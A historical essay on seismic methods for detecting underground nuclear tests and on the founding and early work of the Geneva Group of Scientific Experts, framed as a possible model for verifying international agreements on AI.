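# The Group of Scientific Experts: seismic verification research before the nuclear test ban, and its use as a model for AI

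## How seismology detects a hidden nuclear test

The Group of Scientific Experts was a body of government-appointed scientists, most of them seismologists, that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to work out how states could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions. It designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tried it out in three global tests. For most of those twenty years, the forum it reported to was not negotiating a test-ban treaty. When negotiations began there in 1994, much of the technical design already existed. People who work on international agreements about artificial intelligence now cite the Group because its scientists developed the means of verifying an agreement before one existed.

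That forum was the Conference on Disarmament, where member states negotiate arms control treaties by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. It had 40 members in 1987 and was called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament when it created the Group on 22 July 1976. Three treaties are relevant here. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive). The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 25 September 1990, as van der Vink and Paine record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions,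 but it will not enter into force until all 44 states named in it have ratified it.

The 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests below ground, where they are far harder to observe, but did not much reduce their number. In *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal (1987) told a committee of NATO-country parliamentarians that seismic waves were the only way to detect an underground explosion from a distance. Frode Ringdal directed the Norwegian Seismic Array (NORSAR), an observatory in south-eastern Norway, and was the Group's scientific secretary throughout its existence.

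### Waves, stations and arrays

Earthquakes and underground explosions send out several kinds of wave. P waves are pulses of compression that pass through the deep interior of the earth and arrive first, travelling at about 8 kilometres a second over the shorter distances. S waves shear the rock from side to side and move at roughly half that speed. Surface waves are slow, long-period waves that travel through the earth's uppermost layers. Lg waves are short-period shear waves trapped in the continental crust, and they are often prominent on records made within about 3,000 kilometres of the source. Seismologists call that range regional and the range from 3,000 to 10,000 kilometres teleseismic. Regional signals are more complicated to interpret, but they contain high frequencies that the earth filters out over longer paths.

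A good seismometer can register ground motion of a millionth of a millimetre. But wind, rivers, surf, traffic and factories shake the ground continuously, and this noise can hide a weak signal. Every station therefore has a detection threshold, which depends on the local noise, the distance to the source and the rock in between. Putting the instrument on hard rock in a quiet place lowers the threshold, but only up to a point.

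A seismic array combines recordings from many seismometers to detect signals too weak for one to pick out. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) compares an array to a large antenna that operators can steer. The operators pick a point on the earth, calculate how much later a wave from that point would reach each seismometer, shift the recordings to remove those delays and add them together. A signal from the chosen point lines up and grows, while the noise, which differs between instruments, partly cancels. If the noise at each instrument is independent, adding N recordings multiplies the signal by N but the noise only by the square root of N, so 25 seismometers improve the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold.

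Real arrays fall short of this ideal when the signal varies between instruments. NORSAR's original array, about 100 kilometres across, recorded a Soviet explosion in June 1971 twenty times more strongly at one instrument than at another. NORESS, another Norwegian array that opened in 1985, has 25 seismometer sites within a circle 3 kilometres wide. Its designers chose the spacing to suit the high-frequency signals of regional events.

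### Detecting and locating an event

Detection means deciding that something happened. In 1987 a computer at Ringdal's observatory steered about 200 such combined recordings, or beams, at regions of interest around the world. For each beam, it compared the average signal over roughly the last two seconds with the average over roughly the last thirty. It recorded a detection when the ratio of the shorter average to the longer one stayed above a preset level for several measurements in a row.

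To locate an event, seismologists solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. They therefore want P-wave arrival times from at least four stations, and preferably many more, spread around the source. Global networks of the 1980s could locate a well-recorded event to within a few tens of kilometres.

A single array can also estimate a source's location. The beam gives the direction, and the lag between the P wave and the slower S or Lg wave gives the distance. At speeds of 8 and 4 kilometres a second, each second of lag corresponds to 8 kilometres, so a lag of one minute puts the source 480 kilometres away. When NORSAR tried this with only six seismometers, its locations differed from those of the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 kilometres, and the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres or more. But for distant (teleseismic) events,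 even the large Norwegian array had a median location error of more than 100 kilometres.

### From magnitude to yield

Body-wave magnitude, written mb, expresses the amplitude of the P wave after a correction for distance. The scale is logarithmic, and one unit stands for a tenfold change in amplitude. To turn it into an explosive yield, seismologists fit a line to explosions whose yields they know. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the relation for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, crediting it to work that Ringdal and others published in 1992:

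mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45, or about 4.5. For 150 kilotons the logarithm is 2.18, which adds 1.63 and gives 6.08, or about 6.1. On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union set off a small test of about 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan. The formula predicts a magnitude of 3.9 for that yield, and NORESS measured 4.1.

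The constants depend on the type of rock. Seismologists expect these values to hold for the old, stable interiors of much of North America and Eurasia. The Nevada test site lies in younger, more active ground that absorbs more of the signal, and Khalturin and colleagues quote a separate line for it, mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y), which gives magnitudes about half a unit lower for the same yield. Anyone who applied the Nevada line to a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons. This difference was behind a long American dispute over whether Moscow was breaking the 1974 treaty.

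An explosion's magnitude also depends on coupling, which is how much of its energy passes into seismic waves. Ringdal put a 1-kiloton explosion at magnitude 4.0 in hard rock and 3.0 to 3.5 in dry, porous sediment. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) fitted a new line relating magnitude to announced Soviet yields. It left out explosions in cavities or near the surface, since these would not follow the same relation.

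### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Identification is the hardest of the three tasks. Ringdal expected a global network to detect more than ten thousand events a year, almost none of them nuclear tests.

Seismologists can rule out many events as nuclear tests by their depth. Nobody can bury a nuclear device more than a few kilometres down, while earthquakes often start far deeper. Some of the energy from a buried source travels up to the surface, reflects, and reaches the station after the direct P wave. The delay between the two arrivals gives the depth. In rock that carries P waves at 6 kilometres a second, a source 30 kilometres down produces a delay of around ten seconds. For a source at 1 kilometre, the delay is a third of a second and the two pulses overlap. A shallow depth doesn't show that an event was an explosion, because earthquakes can be shallow too.

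The other main method compares mb with Ms, the magnitude measured from surface waves. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions and puts most of its energy into P waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which produces much more shear motion and therefore stronger surface waves. At the same mb, an earthquake normally has the higher Ms. Ringdal illustrated the contrast with NORSAR's recordings of a nuclear explosion and an earthquake, both about 4,000 kilometres away. Relative to its P wave, the earthquake had much stronger surface waves than the explosion.

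By 1987, seismologists could generally identify a well-coupled explosion of 10 kilotons or more with little difficulty. Smaller events are harder to identify because their surface waves fall below the noise level before their P waves do. Analysts can then set only an upper limit on the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. They turn to other signs, such as the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitudes at regional distances, but these are less settled.

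Two small seismic events near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, show how hard it can be to tell an earthquake from an explosion. On 13 June 1995 the Group's experimental data centre reported an event of magnitude 3.4 about 100 kilometres out to sea. Ringdal (1996), in *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995*, pointed out that the margin of error was wide enough to include land. After another such event on 16 August 1997, some scientists argued from the P-to-S ratio that it was clearly an earthquake. Ringdal (1998) disagreed because the ratio at Novaya Zemlya appeared to change with the size of the source, which weakens any comparison with the larger explosions on record. He could not classify either event with confidence.

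Mine blasts add to the number of candidate events. Industrial countries use some 5 million tons of chemical explosive a year, including a few hundred blasts of more than 1 kiloton. The formula for hard rock predicts that this would cause several events an hour between magnitude 3 and 3.5, and in the early 1990s there was concern that blasting would swamp any monitoring system. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than predicted. Firing charges in sequence rather than all at once, along with other features of commercial blasting, typically makes the magnitude 1.5 to 2 units lower than the formula predicts. A few sites still produce large, seismically efficient blasts and may need special attention.

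### Two ways of hiding a test

A state could try to hide a test by decoupling it, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that the pressure spreads over the walls instead of crushing the surrounding rock. An often-used estimate is that full decoupling cuts the amplitude of the seismic signal 70-fold. Because magnitude is logarithmic, this lowers it by log10(70), or about 1.85 units. A 1-kiloton test would drop from magnitude 4.45 to 2.6, and a 5-kiloton test from about 5.0 to 3.1. The 5-kiloton test would then have the same magnitude as a 17-ton explosion in solid rock, which is in the range of quarry blasts.

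In theory, a cavity muffles high frequencies less than low ones, which is partly why NORSAR began recording at up to 50 hertz in 1986. Ringdal and colleagues reported that small decoupled explosions in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed this. High frequencies fade with distance, so they help most at stations fairly near the source.

The alternative is to fire the device just after a large earthquake, so that the earthquake's signal hides the explosion's. NORSAR recorded almost exactly this combination on 14 September 1979. An earthquake of magnitude 5.8 struck Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and one minute later NORSAR picked up the signal of an explosion of less than a kiloton at the test site in eastern Kazakhstan. In the frequency band that the observatory normally used, 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, only the earthquake stands out. When the same recording is filtered to 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, it shows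 the explosion clearly. The original system stopped at 4.5 hertz, so this filtering relied on an upgrade after 1976 that extended some of NORSAR's instruments to 8 hertz.

This recording supports the claim that a state hiding a test in an earthquake would run a serious risk of exposure. The state would also have to keep a device ready for weeks or months, then fire it within minutes of an earthquake it could not predict. Ringdal and colleagues write that the recording effectively eliminated the hide-in-earthquake scenario, but one recording is not enough to establish that. The seismometer was in a part of the array where, as they mention elsewhere, local geology focuses signals from the Kazakh test site, and another station might have recorded a weaker signal. Kvaerna and Kushnir (1991) also added a real signal from Novaya Zemlya to the tail of a real Hindu Kush earthquake and tried to extract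 it with a different filtering method, but the version they had then failed.

### Why monitoring needs many states

On 16 September 1979, Soviet engineers set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a coal mine in Ukraine, apparently to clear the mine of methane. No seismic agency listed the event, and it became publicly known only in 1992, when the newspaper *Izvestiya* reported it. *The Ukrainian event of 16 September 1979* (Ringdal and Richards, 1992) then used NORSAR's archive to show that its automatic detector had picked up the explosion from 2,200 kilometres away, at magnitude 3.3, but had placed it in the Crimea region, nearly 500 kilometres from the mine. An analyst had judged the result too poor to include in the bulletin. By 1992 a group of regional arrays covered northern Europe, and the paper concludes that they would very probably have detected and located such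 an explosion. Identifying it would still have been hard, and probably impossible with distant stations alone.

Using several stations also helps prevent false alarms. NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993) describes a technique that continuously calculates the largest event that could have occurred at a chosen site without standing out in the data. The technique worked reliably to below magnitude 3 for Novaya Zemlya, using two arrays in Norway and one in Finland, all more than 1,000 kilometres away. A quarry blast near one array may temporarily raise the limit there, but it will not produce matching signals at the other two.

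Governments, rather than seismologists, have to decide how low the detection threshold should be. Ringdal noted that many studies required a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion, while others considered 30 per cent enough to deter cheating. The lower figure is stricter than it looks, because if each test had an independent 30 per cent chance of being detected, a series of five would have an 83 per cent chance of being detected at least once. But a weapons programme that needed only one test would face only the 30 per cent risk, so the choice of threshold depends on which kind of programme governments fear.

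Geography limits what any one country can detect alone. Ringdal estimated that a network of distant stations could detect events down to about magnitude 3.5 to 3.8, and that stations inside the monitored territory could reach 3.0, or even 2.5 in some areas. A decoupled one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 2.6, so by these estimates only stations inside the territory could detect it, and only in some areas. The most useful sites are therefore often in or next to the countries that others most want to observe, and those countries must consent to hosting a station and sending out its data. The treaty's present network of 321 stations, which also detects sound in the oceans and samples the air, depends on the same kind of consent.

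## The 1958 Conference of Experts and the research that followed

In 1958, when governments asked scientists to work out how to verify a test ban, the scientists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. This was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test that the United States carried out in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Sealing the explosion in rock avoided the fallout that had alarmed people around the world during atmospheric testing, and the wait for a safe wind, which sometimes delayed American crews by up to three weeks.

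The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, first announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on one recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan instrument recorded many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. Worldwide, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's. Analysts could pick out the right signal because they already knew when and where the explosion had happened. The first figure was far too low, but the second overstated how well a monitoring network could have picked out so weak a signal.

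### The conference in Geneva

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political question that technical experts could not settle. He agreed to the expert talks in May 1958, but the Soviet government expected them to lead to a treaty, while the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

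The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada formed a single delegation under the American physicist James Fisk. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own delegation, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one.

The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground explosions determined how large the network had to be. To tell these explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the direction the ground first moves when the P wave arrives. An explosion should push the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record this first motion clearly for each event.

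Two American physicists calculated that, by that standard, a network would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, supplemented by existing earthquake observatories. The Western side objected that a country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires at its own observatories, which would reverse the recorded motion.

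The two sides reached a compromise by giving up on reliable identification of the smallest explosions. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA declassified in 1993, Western criteria called for 160 to 170 posts to cover explosions of 5 kilotons and above, while Soviet criteria called for 130. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. Histories give totals between 160 and 180 because some count only the land posts and others add about ten ships. Each land post would have had a small array of about ten seismometers and a staff of about 30 specialists.

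The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The rest, about 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one, would remain suspected explosions. The conference did not settle who would decide whether to inspect them. The Western governments wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

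Scoville thought the Soviet scientists would yield to a sound technical case if the West held to it. In his best example, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 recordings of nuclear tests and showed that the Soviet draft's detection ranges for sound waves in the air were much too long. The Soviet side then accepted the shorter ranges with only minor changes. For underground explosions, neither side had a comparable body of data.

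### How the findings came apart

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results had undermined the experts' findings. The signals were weaker than seismologists had expected from the Rainier test, so a given yield now corresponded to a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are far more common. First motion was also harder to read. American officials concluded that the proposed network would meet its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

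Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation (a research institute with close ties to the US military), calculated that setting off an explosion in a large cavity, known as decoupling, could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

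The Soviet Union resisted discussing the new data for most of 1959, then sent its scientists to a second technical meeting that November and December. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), used the verbatim records to reconstruct what happened. Each side fitted its own line relating seismic magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log10(Y)

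Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log10(Y)

The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons and move apart below that, so the disagreement was greatest for small explosions. A 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet line. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would produce a larger signal than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000.

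Much of the gap came from decisions about which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings, as well as stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where a layer deep in the earth weakens the waves. Romney insisted on using all the data. Each choice was scientifically defensible, and later evidence vindicated neither side. At 1 kiloton, the modern line for Nevada falls almost exactly midway between the two sides' estimates, and the line for the main Soviet test site lies higher than even the Soviet scientists had argued.

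Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He did not find that governments had dictated the science. The American instructions contained no order to disagree, and nothing in the records suggests that the Soviet scientists were insincere. Scientists' views on the test ban did not always determine their technical positions either. Latter opposed a ban and the physicist Hans Bethe supported one, yet they presented the decoupling theory together. The Soviet experts attacked it and conceded at most that it was valid in principle. American tests with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the theory, though they showed a reduction smaller than 300-fold.

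The 1958 report had no procedure for revising its findings. Fedorov treated it as binding. He rejected the new measurements because the American seismographs did not meet the agreed specifications, and Fisk replied that no existing instrument met them.

Both sides also distrusted data they could not examine. In March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported a signal as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would produce under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept the comparison because the Soviet Union had given no confirming details. Seismologists today would consider it about right, and it was an early sign of the regional differences in magnitude.

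Romney's numbers turned out to be much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear that almost no Soviet and Chinese earthquakes each year resembled a 5-kiloton explosion. They estimate that the network proposed in 1958, if built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, rather than the magnitude 4 then considered necessary. But that judgement draws on decades of later tests, and neither delegation could have shown in 1959 that it was right.

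### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, responded to the new doubts by appointing a panel under Lloyd Berkner. In March 1959 it recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. It also proposed placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and expected them to identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events. The panel took a less alarming view of decoupling than Latter, estimating that a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold.

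The panel's most lasting effect was on seismology funding. Before 1960 the field received about $0.7 million a year in national support in the United States. The panel outlined a programme of $18 million a year for research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. The Defense Department started the programme in September 1959 under its Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the part on underground explosions became known as Vela Uniform. Ringdal and colleagues put its cost at about $450 million by 1970. The National Academies' *Research Support History* (1997) counts $202 million spent on seismology before 1970. The larger figure may include other work, such as experimental explosions and research on inspections.

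According to Barth, government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and turned a small academic discipline into a large enterprise that joined universities, industry and the military. Before then, seismologists worked at a few dozen institutions and kept mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw. Vela Uniform paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, with 125 stations in more than 60 countries, so that researchers could compare recordings from similar instruments. The data also supported the new theory of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes by the slow movement of large sections of the earth's outer shell.

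According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, a history of the network, the United States presented the stations to host countries as a contribution to basic science and did not fully disclose their use in surveillance. Six of the stations recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test, on 11 October 1961, but most published lists did not identify it as such until the 1980s.

Some of the early results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States set off Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. The depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres, and at that depth the explosion would have been classed as an earthquake. The calculated location was also so far off that the actual site lay outside the area inspectors could have searched under Soviet proposals. First motion proved unreliable too, because background noise often hides the start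 of the signal.

The better method, which compares P waves with surface waves, came too late for the negotiations. In 1963 James Brune and others published measurements of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest produced by explosions with similar short-period waves. In a later worldwide study, seismologists could identify all events of magnitude 4.5 or more by using this method together with depth and location. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, although the standard network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

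Vela's managers also built very large arrays. The one in Montana began operating in 1965 and had 525 sensors spread over 200 kilometres. Its designers assumed that a few such arrays could monitor the whole globe. They wanted another in Norway, where the rock carries signals from the Soviet Union well. The American and Norwegian governments signed an agreement on 15 June 1968, and Norway's defence research establishment built the array as 22 groups of seismometers.

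The United States paid for the array, but a Norwegian research council ran it through a new organisation, NORSAR. The agreement allowed open sharing of the data, so Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, gained first-rate records of Soviet tests and scientists who could interpret them. The agency's budget for seismic research then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $12 million in 1976.

### Three inspections or seven

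While this research was under way, negotiators argued over how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. In 1960 the United States asked for about twenty because it believed that inspecting 30 per cent of unidentified events would deter cheating. By late 1962 it would accept eight to ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that early in 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Moscow was still offering three. The same two numbers came up separately that January in talks about automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

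Better data explain some of the American retreat. Officials had believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 each year, but newer records lowered the estimate to about 40. By 1962 they expected 10 to 15 events of at least that size to remain unidentified each year. If inspectors had chosen among these at random, seven inspections would have covered 47 to 70 per cent, and three would have covered 20 to 30 per cent. Including smaller events would have lowered both shares. Even a team at the right place could have failed to find proof, because finding it might have required drilling many hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

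Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unidentified, but they could not determine how much risk of undetected cheating a government should accept. Soviet leaders also saw each inspection as an opportunity for espionage, a risk that seismic measurements could not assess. Daley therefore treats both numbers as political judgements.

Even if the two governments had agreed on a number between three and seven, they might not have reached a comprehensive treaty. They had not settled how inspections would work, and President Kennedy probably lacked the votes in the Senate. At the final talks in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans tried to arrange meetings between Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, and Soviet colleagues, but the Soviet side said they were all away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators settled for the treaty that left underground tests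 legal and contained no verification provisions. To win his military chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy agreed to keep improving American monitoring, which gave verification research a purpose even without a comprehensive ban.

### From occasional meetings to a standing group

From 1962, test-ban talks also took place in a multilateral Geneva forum that included states without nuclear weapons and later became the Conference on Disarmament. Scientists from several of these states were already studying seismic verification. *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), brought together seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers.

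*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) summarises the study's findings. Seismologists could easily detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more anywhere in the world, and those of 1 to 10 kilotons in most regions. Explosions below 1 kiloton remained difficult to detect, especially if they were decoupled. The study envisaged a network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations, far fewer than the 160 to 170 land posts proposed in 1958. Delegates from many countries welcomed a summary of the study at the UN General Assembly, but no negotiations on a comprehensive ban followed.

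Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the experts' meeting at the Geneva forum on 10 July 1973. Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy submitted papers. One of the American papers contained comments on Japan's method of determining magnitudes, so experts were still discussing how to measure the size of an event fourteen years after the dispute between Romney and Riznichenko. The Italian paper was on prospects for international co-operation.

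Two young scientists from Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, became convinced that occasional meetings would not produce concrete results. They wanted a permanent group of experts with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. In 1976, Sweden brought proposals for international monitoring to the forum.

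## The founding of the Group and its 1978 design

Sweden submitted two papers to the Geneva forum on 26 March 1976. Its delegation said that the technical obstacles to verifying a comprehensive test ban seemed to be gone. One paper outlined a system in which some 50 sensitive stations around the world would regularly send data to an international centre. Canada and Japan were also interested. In 1975 a Canadian delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that experts from Canada, Japan and Sweden had already held two informal meetings.

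The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) records that governments disagreed about what seismology could do. Sweden held that a monitoring system could detect, locate and identify most explosions of about 1 kiloton. The United Kingdom put the limit for existing networks between 3 and 50 kilotons, even if nobody tried to hide the explosion. In April, 16 experts from eight countries met informally in Geneva. The British delegation reported fairly general agreement among them that events below about magnitude 4.5 lay in an "area of darkness".

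The type of rock probably explains part of the gap between the British and Swedish figures. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to a little over 1 kiloton. For dry, porous sediment, where explosions produce much weaker signals, a formula with the same slope gives 20 to 100 kilotons. So two delegations could agree on the smallest magnitude seismologists could identify and still disagree about how large a test might go unidentified.

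Sweden formally proposed a standing group of experts on 22 April. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the idea at the same meeting, but the Americans did so on condition that the experts stick to technical questions and leave governments to judge whether a monitoring system was good enough for a treaty. Canada suggested further changes, and the forum adopted the decision on 22 July after three months of consultation.

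Some members thought the new group would do harm. Mexico complained of a "smokescreen of technical considerations" that hid a lack of political will among some nuclear powers. East Germany feared that technical work would create an illusion of progress. Nigeria regretted that the decision did not tie the work more closely to a test ban. Sweden answered that political negotiations should begin at once, however long the experts needed. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened test-ban talks the following year, so the Group's existence did not keep them from negotiating. But those talks ended without a treaty, which was the kind of failure Mexico had complained about.

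### A narrow mandate

The Group's mandate was to specify an international monitoring system. The experts were to choose a network from existing and planned stations, and to describe the data the stations would supply, the communication links, the work of the data centres and the costs. They were allowed to estimate how well the system would detect and identify events, using existing data or trials with real stations, but not to assess whether it was adequate for verifying a comprehensive ban. Their responsibility was to be "purely scientific", and they did not negotiate.

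These terms avoided two difficulties of the 1958 conference. The Soviet delegation had treated that conference's findings as binding, but sending an expert to the Group did not commit a state to accepting the measures under study as adequate. The Group was also to seek consensus, but if it could not reach one, each expert could put a separate view into the report, so one dissenter could not stop the work.

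The Group studied only seismic methods, not the detection of radioactive material in the air or of sound waves in the air and the oceans. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, attributes this restriction to "political reasons" without explaining them.

Political caution also limited what the Group said about seismology. P. W. Basham, a government seismologist in the Canadian delegation, wrote confidential accounts of the sessions. In *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, Basham (1977) says that American experts in particular argued in August 1976 that the Group should not deal with estimating explosive yield, and that the Group moved the subject to an appendix. By the following summer, the Swedish convenor had cut all the appendix's figures and tables, along with a section on how the relation between magnitude and yield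 differed between the American and Soviet test sites. In *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, Basham (1977) explains that the Swedes had decided not to press controversial points while the three nuclear powers were talking.

### Members and working methods

Twelve member states of the forum sent experts or representatives to the first session, from 2 to 6 August 1976. Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Norway, which were not members, came by invitation. Egypt, India and Nigeria attended. Romania was the only member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at the session, and Western delegations urged the others to join. The Soviet Union and East Germany were taking part by February 1977, and experts from 27 countries had taken part by March 1978. France and China stayed away, as noted in a *Nature* editorial reprinted in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1978). China had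 become an observer by 1984.

The experts divided the first report into chapters and gave each to a small drafting group under a convenor. Canada compiled the tables of stations, and the United States calculated what different networks could detect. The British convenor handled data centres, the Japanese convenor communications and trials, and the West German convenor costs. Ringdal, the scientific secretary, merged the drafts and revised them between sessions. The text on data centres went through four versions at one session in summer 1977. Language was also an obstacle, and in February 1977 the English-speaking experts had to piece together the Soviet position on supplying station data from several poorly interpreted statements.

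Dahlman recalls that the Group met for four weeks a year. Its session dates from 1977 to 1983 add up to between two and a half and four weeks a year. Hundreds of people did most of the work in their own countries, where they built stations and analysed data.

The Group elected its own chairman and had only two in twenty years. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden led it from 1976 until his death in November 1982. Ola Dahlman, who had helped to conceive the Group, succeeded him on 10 February 1983. Dahlman credits this continuity, together with the long mandates, for the Group's sustained effort, and notes that international bodies normally rotate the chair. He benefited from this arrangement himself, but the Group's design took many years to develop, and a new chairman every session would have made that harder.

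### How much data should a station send?

The Group proposed that stations supply data at two levels. Level I data were measurements of each detected signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant period, which stations would send routinely with as little delay as possible. Level II data were mainly recorded waveforms, which stations would supply only on request, for events of particular interest.

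Communication links were a major constraint. According to Console, a station would typically detect ten or more events a day, and a 1970s telex line carried 80 bits a second. A single seismometer sampled 20 times a second, at 16 bits a sample, produces 320 bits a second, so sending its full record continuously would take four such lines. The American computer network ARPANET already carried seismic data to Norway and Britain, but Basham reports that extending it worldwide would have cost far too much. The network of the World Meteorological Organization, the UN weather agency, already reached most of the world. It appeared to have room for times and amplitudes, but not for digital waveforms.

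The division into levels did not settle how many measurements belonged in Level I, and the experts argued about this at length in February 1977. Japan's expert objected that the proposed list would give many stations too much work. Sweden's experts thought the list was too short, because they wanted to collect from the start the data needed to identify events. At home they routinely measured every event with a clear enough signal, in order to learn what ordinary earthquakes looked like in each region. Most regions lacked such a reference set, so analysts could not tell whether an odd-looking signal was unusual for its region.

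Basham thought much of the argument unproductive, because the speakers confused when a station should take a measurement with when someone would use it to identify an event. They also had different ideas of what a data centre would do, which the Group had not yet discussed. After the chairman and the American expert John Filson intervened, the experts agreed that all the proposed measurements would be useful at some stage.

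That agreement postponed the question of workload. Basham expected the more modest proposals to prevail, and estimated that even these would require two staff-years and $60,000 a year from Canada. The 1978 report nevertheless listed eight measurements for a weak event and 52 for a strong one, so Sweden got much of what it wanted, at least on paper. Someone at each station would still have to make the measurements, usually by hand, and a later trial confirmed the Japanese concern.

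### Who would run the centres and interpret the data?

The experts disagreed widely about what the data centres should do. Hal Thirlaway, the British convenor, proposed little more than an agency that would locate events and pass on whatever other measurements it received. Canada wanted the centre to screen out obvious earthquakes as well. The Finnish and Norwegian experts seemed to Basham to favour a "super data centre" that would analyse all the available digital data in detail.

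The United States and Britain, however, wanted each government to decide for itself whether an event was an explosion. The Soviet expert held a similar view, and Swedish experts accepted it in private. The Group's design followed this view. The centres would locate events and compile the measurements that help to identify them, and each state would draw its own conclusions. The centres would therefore not have to accuse anyone of cheating, but two states could look at the same data and disagree.

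The number of centres was a more openly political question. The Soviet Union insisted on more than one, with one on its own territory. Several experts said that one was enough on scientific and technical grounds, and the Dutch expert added that any requirement for more was therefore political and not the Group's concern. The Soviet side replied that the weather network had three main nodes, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The Group accepted the political demand for more than one centre but gave a technical reason for it. According to Basham, the experts agreed on wording that called for more than one centre to provide "a reliability acceptable to all".

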